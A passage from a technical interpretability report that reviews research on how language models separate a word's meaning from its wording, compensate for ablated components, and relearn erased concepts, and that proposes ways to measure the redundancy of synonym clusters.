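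The heads also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", the token-level heads attend to "window", the next token to be copied, and the concept-level heads attend to "ane", the word's last token. Earlier research suggests that models gather the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token. The rankings of token-level and concept-level heads had few heads in common, though some heads attended to both places.

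### What models do without each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues then ablated the highest-ranked heads in each list separately. They replaced each head's output with its average over 1,024 random documents, which removes any information the head contributes about the current text. The model saw ten words and the answers for the first nine, and had to supply the tenth answer. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

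| Task | Token-level heads ablated | Concept-level heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copy English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translate into English | unaffected | worse |
| Give a synonym | unaffected | worse |
| Give an antonym | unaffected | worse |

Each kind of head is needed for something the other can't do, so the results don't just reflect one list of heads being more important overall. The model could still copy English words after either ablation because either route is enough, which is what redundancy means here.

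The antonym result shows that the concept-level route carries a word's meaning rather than a ready-made synonym. A model needs the meaning of "begin" to answer with either its synonym, "start", or its antonym, "end", so the route must supply a meaning that other parts of the model can use in different ways.

The central finding came from asking the models to copy whole sentences. After reading one literary sentence twice, the intact Llama-2-7b reproduced it exactly. With 32 token-level heads ablated, it paraphrased:

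| Original | After the ablation |
|---|---|
| "my comments to his lines" | "my comments on his lines" |
| "in many cases have caught myself" | "I have caught myself many times" |
| "from my poet's fiery orb" | "from his fiery orb" |

It also dropped "not without pleasure" and moved "opalescent light" to the end. OLMo-2-7b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced "reread" with "read" and "again". When Llama-3-8b had to copy a short Python loop, it wrote the same computation as a one-line list comprehension.

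These examples are the best evidence for the third explanation, but they show less synonym substitution than the word "paraphrase" suggests. Llama-2-7b kept "reread", "comments", "opalescent" and "orb", and changed mostly prepositions, pronouns and word order. OLMo-2-7b also changed the meaning, since its narrator rereads the poet's lines instead of his own comments on them. The team did not count how often each kind of substitution occurred, so the examples are also anecdotal.

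Other examples were less successful. When asked to copy a list of ten words, Llama-3-8b left out only the numbers, but Llama-2-7b wrote sentences containing the words, and OLMo-2-7b copied none of them.

Pythia-6.9b is the clearest exception. Ablating its token-level heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, and most of the content in its paraphrase of the literary sentence was made up. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of head may be partly fused. If so, models develop separate routes through enough training, not because of the transformer's design.

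### Reading meaning and wording from the same state

The heads' weights provide a way to look for the same separation inside a single activation. Because OV determines what a head passes on, multiplying a state by this matrix extracts the information that the head would copy. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the matrices of the 80 highest-ranked concept-level heads in Llama-2-7b:

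L_C = Σ O_h V_h

They called the result a concept lens. The same sum over 80 token-level heads gave a token lens, L_T.

They tested the lenses with word arithmetic, a method from research on word2vec. If the step from a country to its capital is the same for every country, then

L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China) ≈ L(Beijing)

An answer counts as correct if the capital is closer to the computed vector than any other word in the task. Accuracy reached 80% with the concept lens and 47% with the raw states. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after five examples.

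The token lens did better on changes of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either lens, since "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning and spelling. Plural forms of verbs worked only with the token lens, as one would expect, since "search" and "searches" differ in grammatical agreement but hardly at all in meaning.

The separation was imperfect, since neither lens beat the sum over all the model's heads for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. The word "subspace" is also slightly loose here. Eighty heads with 128 dimensions each can cover all 4,096 dimensions, and both lenses did have full rank, so neither deletes any direction completely. But accuracy did not fall when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, so the useful information occupies about 6% of the dimensions.

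Word arithmetic is a poor test for synonyms. If the concept lens removed all trace of wording, "begin" and "start" would have the same vector and their difference would be zero, leaving nothing to transfer to another pair. Cosine similarity would be more informative. If the third explanation is correct, "begin" and "start" should be close together after the concept lens and much further apart after the token lens, while "begin" and "beg" should show the opposite pattern.

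### One meaning in several languages

Translations are a stricter test than English synonyms because they often share no letters. Feucht, Todd and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 concept-level heads while Llama-2-7b translated a Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They then inserted these outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, and it wrote the Chinese word for "child". The heads changed the meaning of the output but not its language, so they were not carrying the Spanish or Italian word.

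Another set of heads, called function vector heads, carries information about the task, such as "translate into English". When researchers copied these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model's answer kept its meaning but was in English instead of Russian. This didn't work for every combination of languages. In both Llama models, the highest-ranked concept-level head was also the highest-ranked function vector head, so the two roles are not strictly separate.

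*Translation Heads (2026)* similarly distinguishes "language heads", which identify the language to write in, from "translation heads". *The Interlingua Hypothesis (2026)* found that mostly the same heads matter for translation in all 56 directions between eight languages, although Hebrew and Hindi differed more from the rest. But ablating ten of these heads also weakened two models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages.

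Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, came closer to isolating a meaning without its wording. They averaged a model's activations for one noun over many language pairs, then inserted the average while the model was translating another noun between two different languages. For a French–English prompt, the average covered 42 pairs with seven input languages. If each language's word adds its own perpendicular part of length one, the average of the seven parts has length 1/√7, or about 0.38, while the shared meaning keeps its full length.

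For most language pairs, EuroLLM-1.7B expressed the inserted meaning in the output language about as accurately as it translated the word normally, or more accurately. Native speakers classified some of the outputs as synonyms, such as "foreigner" for "outlander", and others as broader terms, such as "drink" for "liquor". Category neighbours, such as "dress" for "skirt", were relatively common. Inserting a meaning without its wording can therefore produce a synonym, as the third explanation predicts, or a word that is only close in meaning.

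Averaging also changed which meaning of an ambiguous word the model translated. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" before averaging and "attorney" afterward, because the average came from languages that have different words for the two meanings. The study covered only nouns, so it doesn't show whether a verb such as "begin" would behave the same way.

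Models learn the two abilities at different times during training, which is further evidence that they are distinct. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and saved it 200 times during training. By 9.5 billion tokens, the model could repeat a given word with 94.1% accuracy. At around 11 billion tokens, it first translated words that share no tokens with their translations. Between those two points, more than half of its attempts at translation were copies of something in the prompt.

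Halving the attention value weights in the first three layers made the model copy the source word less often, but lowered its translation accuracy by less than four percentage points. The additional errors were mostly on words that are identical in both languages, where copying gives the right answer.

In one of its errors, the model carried over part of a word's spelling but not its meaning. Asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, it wrote "irréparable" instead of "erroné". It had copied the first token, "irr", and completed it as a French word with a different meaning.

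### From a whole route to a single word

None of these experiments removed a single word from the model's internal state. Ablating token-level heads interferes with exact copying of every word, but it leaves "begin" in the earlier text, where concept-level heads can still read its meaning. Ablating the direction for "begin" changes the residual stream, which both kinds of head read, so it may damage the meaning too.

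Copying is also a special task because a token-level head needs an earlier occurrence of the word. In "Let us ___ the meeting", neither "begin" nor "start" has appeared before, so the head has nothing to copy, and the choice between them must depend on something else. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs (2026)* tested both kinds of head on a different problem, choosing the right pronoun for a person, and found that ablating concept-level heads caused large, consistent drops in accuracy. But this task also depends on a pronoun that occurs earlier in the text.

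When Feucht, Todd and colleagues repeated their ablations with single-token words, the two routes were still distinguishable, but less clearly. Token-level heads may help to translate such words. Most members of a synonym cluster such as "begin" and "start" are single tokens, so the evidence is weakest for the words most relevant to this report. An ablated head may also seem unnecessary only because other heads compensated for it.

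In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) edited word directions instead of heads. They showed the Canadian flag to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, and swapped the J-lens directions for "Canada" and "Australia". The swap changed the model's answer to "Australia" when they asked for the country. When they asked for the capital, the model still answered "Ottawa". The edit changed the name of the country but not the information that the model used to find its capital.

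Huang and Wang also removed information about a country by replacing the part of the state along a chosen set of directions with the corresponding part from a run on a plain grey image. They compared removing the country's name alone with removing sets that added spelling variants, related forms such as "Canadian", translations and initial fragments. Few other studies compare removing one word with removing its cluster. Almost all answers to questions about capitals stayed correct after either removal. Even removing the largest set, 35 directions chosen to reconstruct the state, including ones for associated words such as "maple", changed only a small minority of answers.

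More answers failed when they removed words for the capital itself, and the number rose markedly once the set included the fragments that begin the capital's name. Presumably the model could otherwise spell out "Ottawa" from smaller tokens, as it could replace "begin" with "Begin". Tokens in the cluster could therefore substitute for one another in writing the answer, while the country's meaning reached the answer mainly by means other than words for the country. The pictures may have contributed to this, since an image has no token that the model can tie the concept to.

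### Ablating one word's wording

A small calculation shows why it matters which part of a word an experimenter removes. Suppose the state in a "begin" context is c + t, where c is the meaning that "begin" shares with "start", t is the wording of "begin", and the two are perpendicular vectors of length one. With r = 0.5 in the earlier decomposition, the direction for "begin" is (c + t)/√2. The direction for "start" is the same except that its own wording, which is perpendicular to both c and t, replaces t.

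| Part removed from the state | Score of "begin" | Score of "start" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| the whole "begin" direction | 0 | 0 |
| wording (t) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| meaning (c) | 0.71 | 0 |

Removing the whole word direction removes both meaning and wording, even though the state stores them separately. The third explanation therefore predicts that the model will use a synonym after an ordinary word ablation only if the word direction mostly encodes wording, or if the meaning also comes from a position or layer that the edit left unchanged.

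Removing only the wording of "begin" leaves it as likely as "start", so the model can produce either. Banning "begin" at the output reduces its probability to zero. The ratio test cannot distinguish these two edits because neither changes the score of "start".

With the lenses of Feucht and colleagues, an experimenter could ablate the wording and concept parts of a word separately. The strongest input directions of L_T span what the token-level heads read. The experimenter would first project the "begin" direction onto these directions, subtract any overlap with the concept subspace, and ablate what remains at the position of the word. A second run would ablate the concept part instead. A third, as a control, would remove an equally large piece of an unrelated word's wording.

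If the model carries meaning and wording separately, the first edit should make it sometimes write "start" when copying "begin", but it should still translate "begin" correctly and copy other words exactly. The second edit should disrupt the translation without affecting the copying. Running the same edits on "Let us ___ the meeting" would show whether the separation extends beyond copying.

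## The model rebuilds what was removed

The first three explanations depend on something the ablation leaves in place: a shared component, another active word, or a meaning stored apart from its wording. In the fourth, other parts of the model produce the substitute after "begin" is removed, so it need not exist beforehand.

The best argument that the model rebuilds what was removed is that an ablation deletes a result but leaves the information it was computed from. If an experimenter deletes "begin" halfway through the network, later layers can still use the prompt, "Let us ___ the meeting", to compute again that the gap needs a verb of beginning. If the ablation also blocks the "begin" direction in those layers, the result may appear along the "start" direction instead.

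A model can rebuild a removed concept in three ways, and each needs its own evidence. Later layers can compensate for the edit within one forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces a token. The model can also recover the concept from a place the edit didn't reach, such as the table of vectors for its input tokens. Finally, further training can teach it the concept again. Training can't explain a substitute that appears immediately after the edit, but if the model relearns the concept quickly, much of it may still have been there.

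### Direct and total effects

Researchers detect compensation by comparing two effects of removing a component, such as an attention head. The total effect is the change in the model's output when all later components recompute their outputs after the removal. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output.

The direct effect is easy to calculate because each head adds its output to the residual stream. If the researcher holds the final normalisation fixed, a head that adds the vector o contributes o·u_w to the logit of word w, where u_w is the word's unembedding vector. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

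self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so other changes in the model made up for 60% of the loss.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first reported such compensation in 2022, in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which three heads called name movers help write "Mary" after the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The logit of "Mary" normally exceeds that of "John" by 2.57. Ablating the three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much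 damage as the sum of their individual effects.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that whole layers can compensate for one another. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect on the model's answer to be at least as large as the direct effect, which excludes changes in later layers, because removing a layer might also disrupt those layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

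Late MLP layers also responded. They normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers.

The model developed backups even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, one suggested cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favours networks that have backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour backups in a similar way, but they did not test this.

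Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports compensation in newer models too. In small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, it occurs among pairs and trios of attention scores, which determine where a head attends. Training can also change the amount of compensation. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair of one name-copying head grew as researchers fine-tuned the model on the task with "Mary" and "John".

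### How normalisation imitates repair

Some apparent self-repair involves no response from any head or MLP. Before the unembedding step, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a component usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S', and all the remaining logits grow. Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) logit + (S/S') ΔDE

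Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S is 2% larger than S'. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough indication. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a smaller effect in GPT-2 XL, where normalisation restored at most 0.21 logits and slightly increased the damage once more than about 140 heads were removed. The studies used different models and tasks, so the estimates don't necessarily conflict.

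The same effect could mislead an experimenter who ablates a word. Subtracting the part of h that lies along v can only shorten h, because |h'|² = |h|² − (h·v)². If a tenth of the squared length lies along "begin" just before the final normalisation, removing it multiplies the logits of all tokens whose directions are perpendicular to v by 1.054. Logits of 10 for "start" and 2 for an unrelated token become 10.5 and 2.1, which raises the odds of "start" over the unrelated token by a factor of about 1.5.

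This would pass the ratio test for internal redundancy, even though no part of the model has compensated. The effect will usually be smaller, because a tenth of the variance is probably too high an estimate for one word. In Sonnet 4.5, the whole J-space component never exceeded that share. An experimenter can rule out the effect by freezing S at its original value. Gong and colleagues could identify the backup heads more easily when they froze normalisation.

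### Releasing a brake or switching on a backup

Even when later components respond, they may not be rebuilding anything. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3x rather than x. The formula counts the other 0.7x as self-repair, but the neuron has only stopped cancelling part of the head's output.

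McGrath and colleagues use a simpler model to show why the total effect isn't enough to distinguish these cases. A component supplies x, which is normally u and becomes 0 when the component is removed. The output is y = x + f. If f is always −x, the output is zero with or without the component. If f is normally 0 but becomes u when the component is removed, the output is always u. Removing the component has zero total effect in both versions, but only the second contains a backup.

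Rushing and Nanda found many cancelling neurons. They examined the cases where one head in Llama-7B mattered most, and in over 40% of them, the neuron with the largest response made up for 10% of the head's direct effect. Different neurons compensated on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest responders on more than 16% of the tokens.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such cancellation explains self-repair in general. They asked four models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal λ in these core neurons from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false statements) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later component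 supported the correct answer.

A backup that switches on should contribute the same amount until the signal becomes weak enough, then start to contribute more. Ahmad and colleagues instead found a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the component's contribution when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core neurons. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so they opposed the core neurons' signal, and the opposition shrank as the signal did. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the values at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In these models, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

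This is good evidence that much of the compensation comes from opposition that existed before the ablation, but weaker evidence that all of it does. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, tested mostly one kind of task, and acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. In the task with "Mary" and "John", seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

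Gong and colleagues defend the idea of dormant backups. They measured how much ablating each head changed the output, first in the intact model and then with the three name movers removed, and ranked the heads by the increase. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking calculated from the intact model alone scored 0.67.

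Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the heads their method had selected at their original outputs, the margin fell sharply. The repair therefore depended on these heads changing their outputs. But the method compares only two states, with and without the name movers, so it can't show whether the heads switched on suddenly or responded in proportion.

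Removing a word can also raise a synonym's logit by ending its suppression, without any component producing the synonym afresh. Suppose "start" would have a logit of 5, but a later neuron subtracts 2 from it whenever "begin" is fully active. Removing "begin" then raises the logit of "start" from 3 to 5. An experimenter could test for this by removing "begin" a quarter at a time. If the logit of "start" rises by 0.5 at each step, the neuron is suppressing it less, but if the logit stays at 3 and then jumps, another component has switched on.

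### Why repair might produce a different word

The backup heads restored "Mary" itself rather than another name for her. Similarly, if an experimenter ablates "begin" at one layer and later layers compensate, we would expect them to restore "begin". This may be how Qwen still got about half of its answers right after Wang and Reid removed each answer's own direction.

The iterative inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda discuss, gives more reason to expect a synonym. Under this hypothesis, each layer takes the current state as a guess at the next token and refines it. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the earliest one to detect that the task is needed does it and signals that it is complete. If that head is missing, the task still needs doing, and a later head can do it. If the task is to write a verb of beginning and "begin" is blocked, the later head might write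 "start".

Some evidence supports this account. The backup heads also copy names in other texts, where the name movers are intact, and they start copying them in this task when they receive the state that the name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda noticed that the model doesn't seem to compensate for removed induction heads, though they call this observation anecdotal.

Neither they nor McGrath and colleagues could have detected a synonym with their main measure, which compares the logit of a single token before and after the ablation. If "begin" fell and "start" rose to replace it, the measure would show a loss with no repair. Their results therefore don't show how often compensation changes the word.

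### Holding the J-space fixed

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found a way for a model to rebuild word directions from other information. In their test with 90 two-step questions, described earlier, swapping combinations of 25 J-lens directions changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Each combination was part of the vector for the question's unstated concept, and the rest of the vector held roughly 85% to 90% of the variance.

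Swapping the remainders instead succeeded 28% of the time, even though the original J-lens part stayed in place. Suppose the model has to name something about China, and the swap inserts the remainder for France. Later layers either use this remainder directly or first convert it into J-lens words such as "France".

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the second swap while clamping the J-space coordinates for the concept, which means resetting them to their values from the unedited run. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, or from about 25 prompts to about 5. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to pass through the J-space. When the model had to name an item from a category, swapping remainders brought the new item into the five most likely answers in 5% of trials without the clamp and in none with it.

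These results support the idea that later layers can write a concept into the J-space after an edit elsewhere, but they don't show that a synonym replaces an ablated word. The experiment inserted information about a new concept instead of removing a word, so the model wasn't making up for a loss. The clamp also held up to 25 directions at once, plus the word for the concept if it wasn't already among them, and the model may have needed only that one word. Finally, the clamp kept the original concept's words at their normal strength, so it may have opposed the swap as well as blocking the route.

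Researchers could test this with synonyms by ablating "begin" while clamping "start", "commence" and the rest of the cluster at their normal levels. If the model still used the concept, the cluster's normal activity, or something outside the cluster, would be enough to support it. If the model could use the concept after the ablation alone but not with the clamp added, it would need the synonyms to become more active after the ablation, as in the fourth explanation.

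### Recovering a concept from the token embeddings

To compensate for an edit within a forward pass, the model needs another source of the removed information. One source is the embedding matrix, which holds the vector that each input token starts with in the residual stream. Tokens used in similar contexts have similar embeddings, so the vector for "Hogwarts" already contains information that links it to "wand" and "Harry". Editing the MLP layers doesn't change these embeddings.

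Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that this is partly why attempts to erase knowledge from a model often fail. Their method, EMBER, permanently edits the embeddings of a few tokens:

1. Collect 300 sentences about the concept from Wikipedia and 300 from Wikipedia in general.
2. Arrange the embeddings of all tokens in these sentences as the columns of a matrix, and approximate it by a product ZY. The columns of Z are directions called features, and Y gives the amount of each feature in each token. For each feature, keep only the 1% of tokens with the largest amounts.
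3. Select the features that are much stronger in tokens found only in the concept's sentences than in tokens found only in the general ones. A language model then checks that each selected feature's tokens fit the concept.
4. Subtract the selected features from the embeddings of the concept's tokens.

The last step replaces the embedding e_t of token t with

e_t − δ Σ_i Y_it z_i

where the sum runs over the selected features z_i and δ sets the strength. At δ = 1, the edit subtracts exactly the amounts found in step 2. Because a feature is a direction that several tokens have in common, this resembles removing the shared component of a cluster from every member, although the members here are associated words and not synonyms.

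Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and World War II, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used it both alone and combined with methods that edit the MLP layers. RMU, one of these methods, pushes the model's activations on texts about the concept towards random vectors, while CRISP trains the model to suppress the relevant SAE features. The table shows Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concepts. Guessing gives 25%, and the unedited model scored 84.4%. For the relearning test, the team trained each edited model on a few paragraphs about the concept and then tested it again.

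| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |

The two RMU rows are the most informative because both versions seemed to have erased the concept completely, yet a little training restored far more of it when the embeddings were intact. Models with similar accuracy immediately after an edit can therefore differ greatly in how much of the concept remains. Accuracy recovered least, from 29.1% to 35%, when EMBER was combined with a method that removes directions from the MLP weights. In Gemma, adding EMBER to RMU lowered accuracy after relearning from 56% to 47%, and adding it to CRISP lowered it from 55% to 42%.

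Llama's accuracy was still 45.8% after EMBER alone, so the embeddings are not the only place the concept is stored. In a control that replaced the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, accuracy stayed at 69.6%. That replacement removes everything that distinguishes one edited token from another, so EMBER's larger effect can't come from removing more information from them. It likely comes from subtracting more of a feature than the token contains (δ above 1), which Suslik and colleagues often found to work better. This pushes the embedding away from the concept, as subtracting overlapping word directions separately does.

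The edit changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary, and its side effects depended on the token. After erasing Harry Potter, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry, but it responded to a question about the main character of "Harry Potter" with a request for context. After erasing Valentine's Day, Llama described the scent of a rose normally but failed in different ways on two forms of one word. It defined "romance" as a style of music, and it produced a repetitive loop in response to a request for a "romantic" film.

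### Relearning after pruning

EMBER's relearning test measures how much knowledge returns, but not where. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) investigated where a concept reappears. They used three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, which they had trained to label names of people, places and organisations in text.

To find the neurons for place names, they ranked each neuron by the difference between its average activation on tokens labelled as locations and its average activation on all other tokens. They then pruned the top half of the model's neurons by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the model on the labelling task. The table shows the F1 score for all types of name. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

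| Stage | DistilBERT, concept neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, concept neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and recovered most of it within two epochs. The DistilGPT2 result is less convincing. Pruning random neurons did much more damage than pruning the supposed concept neurons, which suggests that the ranking did not identify the neurons that mattered most for the task. The model also ended up better than it was before pruning, so some of its apparent recovery was probably just the benefit of more training.

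The retraining data contained labelled place names, so retraining taught the models the task again. To show that part of the concept had survived, researchers would have to compare these models' progress with that of equally damaged models that had never learned the concept.

In DistilBERT, layer 6 had the highest proportion of location neurons before pruning, and layer 4 had the highest after retraining. To see what these neurons had represented earlier, Lo and colleagues took the five tokens that activated each neuron most strongly before pruning and the five that did so after retraining. They averaged the word2vec vectors of each set and compared the averages by cosine similarity. One neuron's top five tokens originally included "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, they included "Egyptian", "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus".

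In DistilBERT, neurons that strongly relearned locations tended to have represented something similar before. We would expect this if a concept were easier to rebuild in related neurons. But in DistilGPT2, most neurons had a similarity above the 0.5 threshold whether or not they had relearned locations. Lo and colleagues caution against drawing a definite link. Even a clear link would not show that a concept returns through its synonyms, because "Egyptian" is related to place names but is not a synonym for one.

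### Asking in different words

An erased concept may seem to return only because the question is asked differently. Suslik and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ye and colleagues, which found that erasure often depends on the form of the question. A model may be unable to write an answer but still choose it from a list.

Their results with RMU on Gemma show this gap. Accuracy fell from 52.3% to 7.3% on open-ended questions, but only from 73.3% to 43.4% on multiple-choice questions, still well above chance. RMU had reduced the model's ability to produce the answers more than its ability to recognise them. Adding EMBER lowered the multiple-choice score to 29.9%, though the open-ended score rose slightly, to 12.0%. The researchers had chosen the settings using multiple-choice questions, so the low open-ended score shows that most of the erasure carried over to a format they had not used for tuning.

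However, changing the format changes the task as well as the wording. A paraphrase test would change only the wording, for example by asking in which year World War II "began" and in which year it "started". If an edit lowered accuracy only on the "began" question, it would have damaged the route from that word to the answer. If it lowered accuracy equally on both, it would have affected something the two words share.

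EMBER edits only English tokens, so Suslik and colleagues expect that a question in another language could still reach the concept through tokens the method left unchanged.

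## How to measure the redundancy of a synonym cluster

A measurement of redundancy has to start from a list of words for the same concept, because an edit that misses some of them can leave the concept usable. The experimenter then removes the words one at a time and together, and compares the damage. For example, "fake", "forged", "false", "counterfeit" or "bogus" could complete the sentence "The guard held the passport up to the light and saw that it was ___".

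### Choosing the words

The words whose vectors lie nearest to "fake" would make a poor cluster, because they would probably include "genuine", which occurs in the same contexts. It is better to test whether one word can replace another:

1. Collect candidates from the model's most likely tokens in the gap, from its J-lens readouts, and from a thesaurus and a translation dictionary.
2. Put each candidate into the sentence and check that the old and new sentences imply each other. "Forged" passes. "Expired" fails, because an expired passport may be genuine.
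3. Repeat this for every context in the experiment. "False" can replace "fake" before "passport" and before "eyelashes", but "forged" can do so only before "passport".
4. Treat "fake", "Fake" and the fragment "fak" as one member and remove them together, so that the size of the cluster counts different words and not entries in the vocabulary.

Either people or a language model other than the one being tested can make these judgements. The experimenter should choose the cluster using one set of prompts and measure its redundancy on another, since a list fitted to one set may not work on others.

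The list of synonyms will still have gaps. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, many of which may be partial synonyms, so researchers rarely know every member of a cluster. If the list omits a word, the concept can seem to survive the removal of its whole cluster when that word was never removed.

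Including a word that doesn't belong in the cluster may do less harm. Gong and colleagues tested this with attention heads by adding irrelevant ones to the three name movers. Their score for identifying the backups fell from 0.94 to 0.92 with one irrelevant head and to 0.74 with four. Nobody has shown that word clusters tolerate errors this well.

### Removing one word, several words and all of them

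The experiment needs two kinds of task. In one, the model writes a word from the cluster, as in the passport sentence. In the other, it has to use the concept without writing the word. For example, it could decide whether the guard should let through a traveller whose passport names a country that has never existed.

To put different measurements on one scale, the experimenter also needs matched prompts from which the concept is absent, such as one with a real country in the passport. If m is the quantity measured, the remaining effect is

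(m_ablated − m_absent) / (m_intact − m_absent)

This measure is 100% when the ablation changes nothing and 0% when the model behaves as if the concept had never been there. A negative value is a sign that the edit has pushed the activation past zero and reversed the concept.

The next step is to ablate each word alone, then each pair, and so on up to the whole cluster, always using the joint projection at the same layers and positions. Five words have 31 non-empty subsets, so an experimenter can test them all. The 28 tokens from the blackmail experiment have about 268 million, so the experimenter would instead have to remove the words in several random orders and average the results.

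The removal curve plots the remaining effect against the number of words removed. The table shows this curve for some simple ways five words could produce the effect. In the shared-component rows, every pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.4, and the activation lies along the component they share.

| How the five words work | 1 removed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes a fifth | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
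| Any one is enough | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All five are needed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared component, total score | 48% | 26% | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| Shared component, behaviour if a word needs half its score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared component, behaviour if a word needs a quarter of its score | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

None of the studies described so far includes such a curve for a synonym cluster. Huang and Wang's study, which uses growing sets of words for a country and its capital, comes closest.

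Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, plotted a similar curve for attention heads. They switched off a growing share of a model's heads, in a chosen order and in five random orders, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Comparing the orders shows how much the damage depends on which heads are switched off first. For a synonym cluster, the spread in damage between subsets of the same size shows how much the choice of words matters. If removing "fake" does far more damage than removing "bogus", an average over both would hide the difference.

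In that experiment, the ablated model had to continue the intact model's text at each token, which kept an early difference from growing into a completely different answer. In a test of synonyms, however, the intact model's text may contain "fake", which would reintroduce the removed word through the ablated model's input. The comparison should therefore stop at the first word from the cluster.

### How many directions the words occupy

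The participation ratio estimates how many directions a set of vectors effectively occupies. To calculate it, put the cosines between all n word directions into an n × n matrix, with ones on the diagonal, and find its eigenvalues λ. Then

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The eigenvalues add up to n, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared cosines. If every pair of words has the same cosine r, that sum is n + n(n − 1)r², so the ratio becomes

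n / (1 + (n − 1)r²)

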